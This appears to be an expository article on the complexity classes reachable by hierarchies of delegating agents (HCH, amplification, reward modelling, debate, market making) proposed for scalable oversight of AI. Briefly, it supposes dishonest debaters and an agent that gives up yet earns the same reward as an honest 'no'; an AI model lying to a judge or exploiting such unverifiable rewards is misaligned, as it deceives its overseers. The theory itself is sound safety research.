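# Computational limits on hierarchies of agents that delegate to one another

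## Delegation trees, budgets and complexity classes

In a delegation hierarchy, one agent receives a question, splits it into parts and passes the parts to other agents, which may split them again. The agents pass their answers back up, and the first agent combines them. The agents may be people, computer programs or AI models. AI safety researchers took up the subject because they wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for any one person to check. Most of the mathematics comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory or other resources needed to solve them.

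### A question split over two levels

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) divides the question of which of two designs for a city's new transit system is better into three: how useful each design would be, what each would cost, and what problems each might run into. The agent asked about usefulness can delegate three further questions, about the needs each design serves, its capacity and its general performance. The agent asked about cost can delegate four, about non-financial costs, construction, maintenance, and how to weigh present costs against later ones. We can assume that the agent asked about problems answers alone.

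The record of who asked whom is a *delegation tree*. Its root holds the original question, and each node's children are the subquestions it passed on. The transit tree has eleven nodes. Its *depth*, the number of levels of delegation below the root, is two. Its *fan-out*, the number of subquestions one agent passes on, is three at the root and four at the agent that deals with cost. If every agent above the bottom level has fan-out b and the tree has depth d, the number of nodes is 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ. With a fan-out of four, the tree has 21 nodes at depth two and 1,398,101 at depth ten.

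The *node budget* is the time one agent may spend on its own question, not counting time spent by the agents it calls. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey by Ought, a research organisation that worked on dividing thinking among many people, each human worker has 15 minutes. The clock stops while a worker waits for helpers, because otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the root worker's 15 minutes. But people can keep thinking while the clock is stopped, so Ought prefers to have a different worker continue from written notes after each pause.

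The *total budget* caps the computing time or the number of calls used by all the agents in a tree together. Eleven agents with 15 minutes each, for example, use 2 hours 45 minutes. In Ought's scheme, an agent that asks a subquestion states how many of its remaining calls the helper may use, and the helper reports how many it used. With ten calls to give out, the root of the transit tree could assign four to the subquestion about usefulness, five to the one about cost and one to the one about problems.

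*Message length* limits how much text one agent can send another, as a question or an answer. A worker with 15 minutes cannot read a list of a million items, so the worker at the root could not receive the task of sorting such a list if the message had to contain the whole list. A *pointer*, a short reference to a text of any length, solves this problem. The worker passes the pointer along and opens only the parts of the text it needs.

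These limits constrain one another, but none of them replaces another. A thousand agents in a line, each calling only the next, form a tree of depth 999 and fan-out one. A root agent that calls 999 others directly makes the same number of calls at depth one, but it would have to read 999 answers within a single node budget. One use of depth is therefore to spread calls across several agents when no single agent could handle them all.

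The *judge* is the limited party, usually standing for a human, who decides whether to trust the result. A *judge query* is either one look by the judge at a bit of the transcript or one question put to a source of human judgment, depending on the theorem. If a city official checks one maintenance estimate against the records and reads nothing else, the official has made one query about a tree of eleven nodes.

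A tree can stay within all these limits and still give a wrong answer. Ought points out that a mistake by the root agent ruins the overall answer, and that a mistake lower down can spread up the tree if the agents who rely on it are careless. The *effective depth* of a tree is the greatest depth at which the root's answer is still reliable within the given budgets.

### Four proposals

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an idealised delegation tree in January 2016 and named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. Using the machine is therefore equivalent to consulting a copy of the person, who can consult further copies without any fixed limit. The person must recognise which questions are easy enough to answer directly, divide the others into easier ones, and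 combine the replies. Someone trying to prove a conjecture might ask for three lemmas, and the copy that receives the first lemma might ask for three smaller ones. If the person always passes the question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and nobody works on the question. Ought treats HCH as the limiting case of its own scheme, with an unlimited number of calls.

Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a way to train a single AI agent towards that ideal. A human expert takes a question, puts subquestions to several copies of the current agent, and combines the answers. The agent then learns to predict the team's answers. At first it answers at random and the human does all the work, but once it has learned the simple questions, the team can answer slightly harder ones, and the agent learns those too. Each round runs only one step of decomposition,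 so nobody runs the whole tree. To save the human's time, a second model learns to imitate how the human chooses subquestions and combines answers. In experiments on five small algorithmic tasks, a fixed program took the human's place. Amplification called it between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments do not show whether people can decompose real problems as well as that program decomposed artificial ones.

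In recursive reward modelling, the human divides up the evaluation of a task rather than the task itself. In ordinary reward modelling, a person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the predictions. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, extended this to work that a person cannot evaluate alone, by letting agents trained on narrower tasks assist. Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the person judges the novel from their reports. The evaluation has to cover every aspect of the work, since an agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. A commenter on *New safety research agenda*, the post that announced the paper, pointed out that Christiano had already suggested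 applying reward modelling recursively.

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents state their answers and then take turns making short statements. The human judge only has to decide which agent gave the most true and useful information. In the transit case, one debater might claim that the first design is cheaper. The opponent disputes the maintenance costs, then one category of maintenance, until the disagreement comes down to a figure the judge can check. The judge follows one path from the root to a leaf and never sees the other branches. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question.

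### What complexity classes limit

Complexity theory describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with n, the length of the input. A *complexity class* is the set of problems solvable within a given resource limit. Theorists usually treat polynomial growth, such as n³, as manageable and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, as impractical. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The classes below contain problems with yes-or-no answers, and N stands for a number written in ordinary digits.

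| Class | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Can a passenger get from one stop to another within 40 minutes? |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution, with no limit on the time to find it | Is there a round trip that visits every stop exactly once? |
| Polynomial hierarchy (PH) | Polynomial time to check the outcome after two opposed sides have made a fixed number of alternating choices | Is there a timetable that still works whichever k roads close? |
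| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no limit on time | Can the first player force a win at Go when the number of turns has a polynomial limit? |
| EXP | Exponential time | Does this program stop within N steps? |
| NEXP | Exponential time to check a proposed solution, which may be exponentially long | Can these types of tile cover an N-by-N floor so that all touching edges match? |
| R, the decidable problems | Any finite time, but the program must always stop with an answer | Is this statement about whole numbers true, if it uses addition but no multiplication? |
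| RE | Any finite time for a "yes"; the program may run for ever when the answer is "no" | Does this program ever stop? |

The examples for EXP and NEXP depend on N being written in digits, because a 31-digit number is enough to specify a run of 10³⁰ steps.

Irving and colleagues connect the first four classes to human supervision by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. If H answers a question q directly, it can solve the problems in P. If an agent proposes a solution x and H only checks it, the question becomes "is there an x such that H(q, x) accepts?", which is the form of every problem in NP. If an opponent can then reply with y, the first agent wins when it has an x that H accepts for every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further reply adds another level, and when the number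 of replies may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE. A program with polynomial memory can work out who wins such a game by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the memory for the next, although this may take exponential time.

Each class in the table contains the ones above it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PH ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊊ R ⊊ RE

The sign ⊊ marks an inclusion that has been proved strict, meaning the larger class contains something the smaller one lacks. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide for every program whether it stops, which separates R from RE. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which is roughly that a computer given substantially more time can always solve more problems. The theorem separates P from EXP, so at least one of the four steps between them must be strict, but nobody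 has proved which. A later version separates NP from NEXP, and such results also show that NEXP is strictly contained in R. Most researchers believe that every step in the chain is strict.

The best-known of these open steps is the one from P to NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he is convinced the two differ but does not expect to live to see a proof. Recent mathematical results from AI have not changed this. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 release solved 372 open problems but brought a resolution of P versus NP no closer. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proof concerns circuits that only add and multiply. Such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones,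 according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), so the proof does not separate any of the classes in the table.

If P equalled NP, which has not been ruled out, the whole polynomial hierarchy would shrink to P, and a debate with a fixed number of rounds could settle only problems that a polynomial-time judge could solve alone. The best-known theoretical result about debate, that it reaches PSPACE, shows a gain over the unaided judge only if P and PSPACE differ, which is also unproved. A proposal that reaches EXP or beyond does show a gain, because P and EXP are known to differ.

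Leike and colleagues cite the general belief that P ≠ NP as support for their assumption that evaluating work is often easier than producing it. The support is loose because a complexity class describes how difficulty grows in the worst case, which is little guide to the difficulty of a particular task of a particular size. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and if they differ, existing programs may still do well on the cases people care about, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity.

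### The human as an algorithm or an oracle

Polynomial time is a convenient model of a person with limited time. It rules out exhaustive search, it does not depend on machine details, and a polynomial number of polynomial-time steps still takes polynomial time. It also lets theorists apply existing theorems about NP and PSPACE to human supervision. Irving and colleagues offer it as a source of intuition about "fuzzy humans" rather than a description of them.

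Taken literally, the model both understates and overstates what a person can do. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, observed that a person can solve small instances of an NP-hard problem but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that task is in P. Complexity classes limit how effort grows with the size of the problem, whereas people have fixed limits, such as the 15 minutes in Ought's scheme.

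Many proofs about polynomial-time algorithms use the algorithm's code, but nobody has the code for a person's judgment of whether a contract is fair. No choice of time limit removes this difficulty. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore model human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The oracle O is a function that takes a string of l bits and returns a single bit. An algorithm M writes down a query z and receives O(z) in one step, however difficult the question. In a second version, the oracle answers each query at random with some fixed probability of "yes", which allows for inconsistent judges.

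In their example, an AI model drafts a contract. M stands for the explicit rules and instructions, and O stands for human judgment and other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but having experts read every draft in full would cost far too much. Treating human judgment as an oracle means it is counted separately, in judge queries, instead of being included in the judge's running time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the typical M as a recursive tree with the human queries at its leaves, which is a delegation tree with people at the bottom level.

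An oracle also changes which theorems hold. Some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them differ, as Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) mentions. A result about human judgment therefore has to *relativise*, meaning it must still hold when every party has access to the same oracle.

### What it means to access a class

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* generalises the debate paper's approach into a definition for comparing proposals. It assumes that the human can solve every problem in P and nothing harder, that training can produce a model of any strength, and that the human can consult the model during training. A proposal *accesses* a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a polynomial-time strategy such that any model optimal under it answers every instance correctly.

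Suppose a single agent is trained to find a round trip through every stop on a map. A human rewards it with one point for a valid trip, half a point for the reply "there is none", and nothing for an invalid trip. Checking a trip takes polynomial time. If a trip exists, an optimal agent presents it, because one point is better than half. If none exists, it replies "there is none", because half a point is the most it can get. An optimal agent is therefore right about every map. The same rewards work for any problem in NP, so this arrangement accesses NP.

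Access is weaker than verification. The human in this example can check a trip but cannot check the reply "there is none". An agent that searched badly and gave up would send the same reply and collect the same half point, so the human can trust the reply only by assuming that the agent is optimal. Debate likewise accesses PSPACE under optimal play, but a polynomial-time human can verify answers only for problems in NP.

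The definition also limits the human's node budget to polynomial time but places no limit on the total budget. The time limit restricts message length too, unless pointers let the human handle texts too long to read. The definition doesn't count the human's consultations with the model, even if the model's answer represents the work of an exponentially large tree. Proofs of access give lower bounds, so a cleverer strategy for the human can show that a proposal reaches a higher class.

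Another comment on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected to the dependence on optimality. If no physical machine can solve problems outside P, and an optimal model under one of these proposals would have to, then nobody can build the optimal model. The safety arguments for these proposals concern optimal models, so they would not cover any model that people do build. A reply in the same discussion accepted that real models will fall short of the optimum, but held that it is still useful to know what happens there, just as a proof that a learning algorithm converges with unlimited data is some reason to trust it with less data. That is fair, but neither a convergence proof nor a proof of access bounds the error at any finite stage. In the round-trip example, a model slightly short of optimal may fail on exactly the maps where the only valid trip is hard to find and the human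 most needs help.

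## What trusted agents can compute at different depths and message lengths

Suppose every agent in a delegation tree is honest, follows its instructions and makes no mistakes. Effective depth then equals depth, and what the tree can compute depends only on its depth, how many calls it makes and how much its agents can write to one another. Here n is the length of the root's question. Each agent has a node budget polynomial in n, so it can make only polynomially many calls and write only polynomially long messages, called short messages below.

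### Polynomially many calls

A tree of agents that makes a polynomial number of calls in total can solve only problems in P, because one computer can do all the agents' work in turn. For example, n² agents that take n³ steps each take n⁵ steps in total. The same limit applies to any tree of constant depth. If every agent calls n others, a tree of depth three has n³ agents at the bottom, which is still polynomial. Delegation may save time because agents can work in parallel, but a tree can get beyond P only if its depth grows with the length of the question.

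This depends on the node budget being a limit on time. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) instead limit how much text a language model has in view at once. Constant depth is then enough for all of PSPACE, because exponentially many calls can run one after another without making the tree deeper.

### Polynomial depth and short messages

A typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether a formula such as this one is true:

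∃x ∀y ∃z [(x or y) and (z ≠ y)]

Each variable is either true or false. The formula states that x has a value such that, whatever y is, some value of z makes the part in brackets true. The root agent asks two helpers, one to assume that x is false and the other that x is true. Each helper asks two more agents about the two values of y, and each of those asks two about z. The eight agents at the bottom only have to fill in the values and check the brackets. The agents one level up, which deal with z, report "true" if at least one of their two helpers does:

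| x | y | Result if z is false | Result if z is true | Does some z work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| true | true | true | false | true |

Each agent that handles y reports "true" only if both of its helpers do. The one that assumes x is false receives one "false", so it reports "false", while the other reports "true". The root needs only one "true", so the formula is true.

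This tree has 15 agents and depth three. A formula with k variables needs depth k and 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 agents, but the messages stay short because each contains only the formula and the values chosen so far. By a standard theorem, a polynomial-time program can translate any problem in PSPACE into a formula of this kind. The root can therefore translate its question before delegating, so trees of polynomial depth can solve every problem in PSPACE.

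These trees can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because one computer with polynomial memory can run the whole tree depth first, just as it can explore a game one line of play at a time. It works through an agent's task until the agent calls a helper, then saves the agent's notes and works through the helper's task. Once the helper answers, the computer keeps the answer and erases the rest of the helper's work. It therefore stores only the agents on one path down from the root at any moment, which is at most four of the fifteen in the example. With depth d and s cells of notes per agent, it needs about d × s cells, which is polynomial if both d and s are. Trees of polynomial depth with short messages therefore reach exactly PSPACE, the class that debate reaches under optimal play.

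### A chain that carries the whole tape

Hubinger applied this kind of analysis to HCH in two posts in 2020. He distinguished *weak HCH*, in which the copies of the human exchange ordinary short text, from *strong HCH*, in which messages may also contain pointers. The first post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, proves that amplification with weak HCH accesses PSPACE, using a different argument from the one above.

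Hubinger's proof simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed list of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Each agent receives the machine's state and the whole tape, carries out one step, and passes the new state and tape to the next agent. The last agent finds that the machine has accepted or rejected, and the agents above it pass that answer back up unchanged. If the machine uses polynomial memory, the tape has polynomial length, and so do the messages.

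However, the chain can be extremely long, because it needs one level for every step and PSPACE allows exponential time. A tape of 50 cells with two symbols has 2⁵⁰ possible contents, about 10¹⁵, and a machine may go through a large share of them before it stops.

PSPACE needs less depth than this. An agent that must run the machine for 2ᵏ steps can ask one helper to run the first half, then give the resulting tape to a second helper to run the second half. If the helpers split their halves the same way, about a million steps take a depth of 20 instead of a million, although the tree then contains about two million agents.

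Making a chain longer does not take it beyond PSPACE either. If each agent makes at most one call, a single computer can follow the chain down while storing only the latest message and a counter. On the way back up, an agent may process the answer it receives, and the computer then needs that agent's notes again. It can reconstruct them by following the chain down again from the root. This is very slow but uses only polynomial memory. Getting beyond PSPACE with short messages requires both exponential depth and agents that make more than one call.

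### Exponential depth and short messages

A machine that runs for exponential time can fill an exponentially long tape, which won't fit in a short message. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* sketched a workaround that asks about only one cell at one time step. Even an exponentially large step number, written in digits, fits in a short message. Hubinger replied that he was already preparing a similar proof, and he published it in July 2020. Sam Eisenstat helped with part of it.

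In this construction every message includes the original question, and agents answer two kinds of query about the machine. One asks for the state and the symbol under the head after i steps. The other asks for the symbol j cells from the head after i steps, where a negative j means to the left. The agents follow three rules:

- For step 0, the agent reads the answer off the original question.
- To find the state and the symbol under the head at step i, the agent asks for both at step i − 1, and also for the symbols immediately to the left and right of the head at that step. The machine's rule gives the new state and the head's movement. If the head moved, one of the two neighbouring symbols is now under it. If not, the symbol under it is the one the machine has just written.
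- To find the symbol at distance j at step i, the agent asks for the state and symbol at step i − 1 and works out the head's movement h, which is −1, 0 or +1. The cell it wants was at distance j + h from the head's old position. If j + h is 0, the machine has just written on that cell, and the agent reports the new symbol. Otherwise, it asks for the symbol at distance j + h at step i − 1.

The third rule, as published, returns the old symbol when j + h is 0, so whatever the machine wrote would be lost from the record once the head moved. The version here corrects this error.

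Take a machine with two rules. In state A, reading 1, it writes 0, moves right and enters state B. In state B, reading 0, it writes 1, moves left and accepts. It starts in state A on the first cell of the tape "1 0", with blank cells on both sides. The root asks for the state at step 2, and the agent that receives this query asks three helpers about step 1:

1. The first helper has to find the state and the symbol under the head. It learns that at step 0 the machine was in state A reading 1, with a blank to the left and a 0 to the right. The machine therefore moved right and entered state B, and the helper reports "B, 0".
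2. The second has to find the symbol to the left of the head, so j is −1. It learns that the head moved right, so h is +1 and j + h is 0. The machine has just written 0 on that cell, and the helper reports "0".
3. The third has to find the symbol to the right, so j + h is 2. It asks for the symbol two cells to the right of the head at step 0 and reports a blank.

The agent at step 2 now knows that the machine was in state B reading 0, with a 0 to its left. The second rule makes the machine move left and accept, so the agent reports "accept, 0" and the root answers "yes". The tree has eleven agents and depth three, and three agents answer the same query about the state at step 0.

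For a longer run, the root computes an upper bound on the machine's running time and asks for the machine's state at that step, assuming the machine stays in its final state after it halts. A run of t steps needs depth t + 1, so exponential depth is enough for every problem in EXP, although no physical machine could run such a tree in full.

Hubinger proved only that weak HCH reaches at least EXP. We can show that it reaches no more by simulating it with a table of every question that an agent could receive. Running the tree depth first would not be enough, because an exponentially deep tree can take exponential memory and far more than exponential time. If messages have at most m bits, the table has fewer than 2ᵐ⁺¹ entries, or about two million when m is 20. The computer goes through the table repeatedly and fills in an answer once the table contains all the answers that the agent would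 need from its helpers. Every pass fills in at least one more entry until nothing more can change, so there are at most 2ᵐ⁺¹ passes. Since m is polynomial in n, the total time is exponential. If the root's tree finishes, the table will contain the root's answer.

The same counting shows that depth beyond this is useless. If an agent receives the same question as an agent above it on its path, it makes the same calls, so the question comes up again further down and the tree never ends. In a tree that finishes, a path therefore never repeats a question and can't be longer than the number of possible questions.

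This upper bound applies to finite trees. Hubinger defines access slightly differently, using a trained model whose answers match what the human would answer while consulting that model. If a chain of questions leads back to an earlier question, a model can satisfy this condition without any finite tree behind its answers, and the table argument does not cover that case. In Hubinger's own constructions, every path ends, either at step 0 or where the machine stops.

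Yang and colleagues proved closely related bounds for language models that call themselves. Their agents compute the machine's state, the head's position and the contents of a given cell, each from answers about the previous step. They also proved that a language model of fixed size can do each agent's part. If L is the amount of text that one call may hold, the system can't solve a problem that needs more than about 2^O(L) steps, provided that its tools are similarly limited. This bound holds for any program that manages the prompts, tools and calls, though a more elaborate one may be useful in practice.

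### Reward modelling and market making

Hubinger extended the results to recursive reward modelling, and to a variant of amplification in which the human gives approval scores, by having the human score the agent on imitation. The human first works out their own answer with the agent's help, then scores the agent's answer by how close it is to theirs. The agent earns the highest score by giving the same answer, so an optimal agent behaves as it would under amplification. Leike and colleagues had proved that recursive reward modelling accesses NP, and Hubinger's posts raised this first to PSPACE and then to EXP. But recursive reward modelling was proposed because evaluating an answer is easier than producing one, and a human who must produce an answer in order to score one loses that advantage.

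*Market making* is a proposal in which one model predicts what the human will conclude and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Training settles when no argument would change it. In the proof, the human accepts only arguments of a fixed form, which state what the simulated machine does in one step and what the first model predicts from there. The human checks the step and uses the first model's other predictions in place of helpers' answers. Like amplification, market making reaches EXP with short messages and R with pointers.

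One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* found these proofs less persuasive than the one for debate, because they simulate Turing machines, and nobody expects the proposals to work that way. The proof for debate works by narrowing down a disagreement, the same process that is supposed to make debaters honest. The criticism is fair, because the bounds show how much a tree of limited agents can compute, but they don't show that a question about transit designs breaks into parts as neatly as a Turing machine's run breaks into steps.

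### Pointers

In strong HCH, the agents can store a Turing machine's tape as two linked lists, one running left from the head and the other running right. Each entry holds one symbol and a pointer to the next entry. An agent opens the entries next to the head, carries out one step and passes two updated pointers to the next agent. Each agent's work does not grow with the length of the tape, so a chain of agents can run any Turing machine that always halts, and strong HCH can decide every problem in R. Ought describes the same arrangement to show that delegation with pointers can carry out any computation.

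A tree of agents that finishes for every question can solve only decidable problems, because an ordinary computer can run the agents one after another and store every text they create. If the tree may run forever when the answer is "no", it can also handle the problems in RE.

Depth still matters when agents have pointers. If agents use the earlier method of splitting a run of 2ᵏ steps into halves, but pass pointers to the tape instead of the tape itself, the tape can be exponentially long, so polynomial depth is enough for all of EXP. Polynomial depth cannot go beyond EXP, because a tree of that depth contains at most exponentially many calls, each taking polynomial time. Pointers reduce the depth needed for EXP from exponential to polynomial, while reaching all of R requires trees with no depth limit fixed in advance. In either case, the text behind a pointer must stay unaltered, although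 no agent reads all of it.

### Measuring an agent's time against its own input

All these bounds assume that every agent runs in time polynomial in n, the length of the root's question. "Polynomial-time agent" could also mean that each agent runs in time polynomial in the length of the message it receives, and messages can then grow at every call. An agent can double a message's length by adding blank space, which takes time proportional to that length. After 100 such calls, the message is about 10³⁰ times as long as the original.

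If each agent's time is measured against the message it receives, message length is no longer capped and most of the distinctions above disappear. In a chain of n agents that each double the message, the last agent receives an exponentially long input and has time to solve a problem in EXP by itself, although the tree contains only polynomially many calls. Hubinger's first chain, in which agents pass on the whole tape, could solve every decidable problem without pointers, because copying the tape takes time proportional to the length of the message that contained it. Hubinger avoids this by measuring time against the original question, which every message repeats.

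Ought's scheme has an even stricter limit. Only finitely many possible messages are short enough for a person to read in 15 minutes, so without pointers a tree of workers with this time limit can distinguish only finitely many questions.

### Alternating Turing machines

Much of this theory is older than the AI proposals. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) defined a Turing machine that can split into several copies at any step. Each copy runs independently and eventually reports acceptance or rejection to its parent, the copy it split from. A parent in an "existential" state accepts if at least one of its offspring does, and a parent in a "universal" state accepts only if all of them do. Copies communicate only with their parent and offspring, so the run is a delegation tree whose agents combine answers using only "or" and "and".

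The running time of such a machine corresponds to the depth of the tree, and its memory corresponds to message length, because each new copy starts with the contents of its parent's tape. Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating polynomial time equals PSPACE and that alternating polynomial space equals EXP. Their upper bounds use the same two simulations as above, a depth-first search for the first result and a table of all possible configurations for the second. Their machine for EXP also works backwards one cell at a time. Since it cannot request a symbol directly, it guesses four neighbouring symbols from the previous step and splits into copies that check each guess. Agents that combine answers in more complicated ways therefore reach no higher complexity class than agents limited to "or" and "and".

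They also proved that alternating logarithmic space equals P. To apply this to delegation, suppose that all agents can read the original question but can send one another only about log n bits. There are only polynomially many possible messages, so a polynomial-time computer can tabulate the answer to each one. A tree of these agents can therefore solve only problems in P, even if it makes exponentially many calls.

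### Hierarchical planning

Researchers on automated planning found a similar sequence of complexity classes. In *hierarchical task network* planning, a program breaks a task into subtasks by choosing from a list of methods, and continues until only basic actions remain. It must choose methods so that all the resulting actions can be carried out from the starting situation. A method for the task "operate the bus route", for example, might be "drive out", "drive back" and then "operate the bus route" again. A list of true-or-false facts describes the situation and serves as a short message passed from each task to the next.

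In *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning*, Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015) worked out how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists. The problem is PSPACE-complete when subtasks have a fixed order, methods have no variables, and no task can lead back to itself. This means that the problem is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it. The hierarchy can't be deeper than the number of task names, but the plan can still be exponentially long. If each task consists of two copies of the task below it, 30 levels produce 2³⁰ actions, about a billion.

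The problem stays PSPACE-complete if a task may repeat itself only as its own last subtask, as in the bus example. No subtasks follow the repeated task, so the list of unfinished tasks stays short. It never has more than k + r × h entries, where k is the number of initial tasks, r is the maximum number of subtasks in any method and h is the number of levels in the hierarchy. This restriction corresponds to a chain in which each agent makes one call and passes the answer back unchanged.

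If tasks may repeat themselves anywhere, the problem becomes EXP-complete. To prove this, Alford and colleagues built plans that simulate an alternating machine. Each plan takes one step, checks everything that follows from it, undoes the step and tries the next possibility. This requires the plan to have work left after the repeated task finishes, which the previous restriction rules out.

Erol, Hendler and Nau showed in 1994 that no program can always decide whether a plan exists when subtasks can overlap in time and may repeat themselves anywhere. Two overlapping tasks can each build up a stack of unfinished work while coordinating through the state they share, and a machine with two stacks can compute anything a Turing machine can. An ordinary delegation tree has only one stack, the agents waiting for answers. The two linked lists in strong HCH are also a pair of stacks, which is why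 pointers have such a large effect.

### Depth, message length and class

The classes in this table are exact for trees that finish, provided each agent runs in time polynomial in the length of the root's question.

| Depth | Messages | Class reached | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with polynomially many calls in total | Short | P | Ordinary polynomial time |
| Any | About log n bits, with the original question open to every agent | P | Alternating logarithmic space |
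| Polynomial | Short | PSPACE | Alternating polynomial time; ordered planning without repetition |
| Exponential, at most one call per agent | Short | PSPACE | Ordered planning with repetition only at the end of a task |
| Exponential, several calls per agent (weak HCH) | Short | EXP | Alternating polynomial space; ordered planning with any repetition |
| Polynomial | Pointers | EXP | Ordinary exponential time |
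| Any finite depth (strong HCH) | Pointers | R | Turing machines that always stop |

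## The cost of running the whole tree

A tree that decides whether a formula with 100 variables is true needs a depth of only 100 but about 2.5 × 10³⁰ agents. We therefore can't tell from the complexity class that a kind of tree can reach whether running one is practical. Running a tree takes calls, memory and waiting time, and the limit on calls is usually reached first.

### Total calls

If every agent above the bottom level has fan-out b, a tree of depth d has bᵈ agents at the bottom level alone. With a total budget of B calls, bᵈ cannot exceed B, so d is at most the logarithm of B to base b.

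For a fan-out of ten and a budget of a million calls, this logarithm is six, but the budget allows only five full levels below the root because the levels above the bottom use calls too. Those five levels take 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 calls. A sixth would take another million, and the remaining 888,890 calls would fill about nine tenths of it. Each further level needs about ten times the budget.

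| Fan-out | Full levels with a million calls | With a billion | With a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 28 | 38 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The trees that evaluate formulas have a fan-out of two and one level per variable, so a million calls are enough for 18 variables and a trillion are enough for 38. If each agent is a person who works for 15 minutes, the five-level tree with a fan-out of ten takes 27,778 hours of work in total, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person.

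The logarithmic limit applies to trees that branch fully at every level. If nine of the ten helpers at each level can answer directly and only one has to delegate again, each level takes ten calls, so a million calls are enough for 100,000 levels. How deep a tree can go therefore depends on how many subquestions are hard enough to need further delegation.

Christiano also described versions of HCH in which every question carries a budget of calls that its subquestions must share. Starting with a million calls, a person who asks ten questions has 999,990 left and can give each helper 99,999. If everyone below also asks ten questions and splits the rest equally, the agents on the next four levels get 9,998, 998, 98 and 8 calls each. The budget shrinks with every call, so the tree always ends, even if each person just passes the question on unchanged. A limit on depth alone would also end the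 tree, but would still allow bᵈ agents at the bottom.

The drawback is that a person has to divide the budget before anyone knows which subquestion is hardest. With a fan-out of ten, a helper that gets a tenth of the calls it needs can delegate one level less deep. Ought's scheme makes this easier to correct because the person can give one helper's unused calls to another.

### Memory

If a tree has five levels below the root, one computer running it depth first never has to hold more than six agents' notes at once. Memory matters more in very deep trees, such as long chains.

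Complexity theorists study this cost through the *tree evaluation problem*, which Stephen Cook and colleagues defined in 2012. Each leaf of a tree holds an m-bit answer. Every other node has a table that gives an m-bit answer for each possible combination of its b children's answers, and the task is to find the root's answer. This is a delegation tree in which the tables specify every agent's judgment in full.

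Running such a tree depth first takes about b × m × d bits of memory. In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz published an algorithm that needs only about b × m + d × log(b × m). Until then, it had seemed plausible for years that no method could do much better than depth first. For a fan-out of ten, answers of 10,000 bits and a depth of 1,000, the algorithm reduces the memory from about 100 million bits to about 117,000, ignoring constant factors. Each extra level adds about 17 bits instead of 100,000.

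*Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) describes the main idea. The algorithm doesn't write each new value into free memory, but adds a multiple of it to memory that is already in use. Suppose an agent answers 1 ("true") if both its helpers do and 0 ("false") otherwise, so that its answer is the product of theirs. The computer has two cells that hold the numbers 3 and 1, which it needs for another part of the tree. It does all arithmetic modulo 5, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5. In each of four rounds, it multiplies the old numbers by a different factor, adds one helper's answer to each cell, and adds the product of the two cells to a running total. If both helpers answer 1, the rounds go like this:

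| Factor | First cell (3 × factor + 1) | Second cell (1 × factor + 1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The total is 4, and dividing it by the number of rounds gives 1, the correct answer. The old numbers don't affect the total because the factors add up to 10 and their squares to 30, both multiples of 5. After each round, the computer subtracts the helpers' answers, so the cells hold 3 and 1 again. Every level of the tree can therefore use the same few cells.

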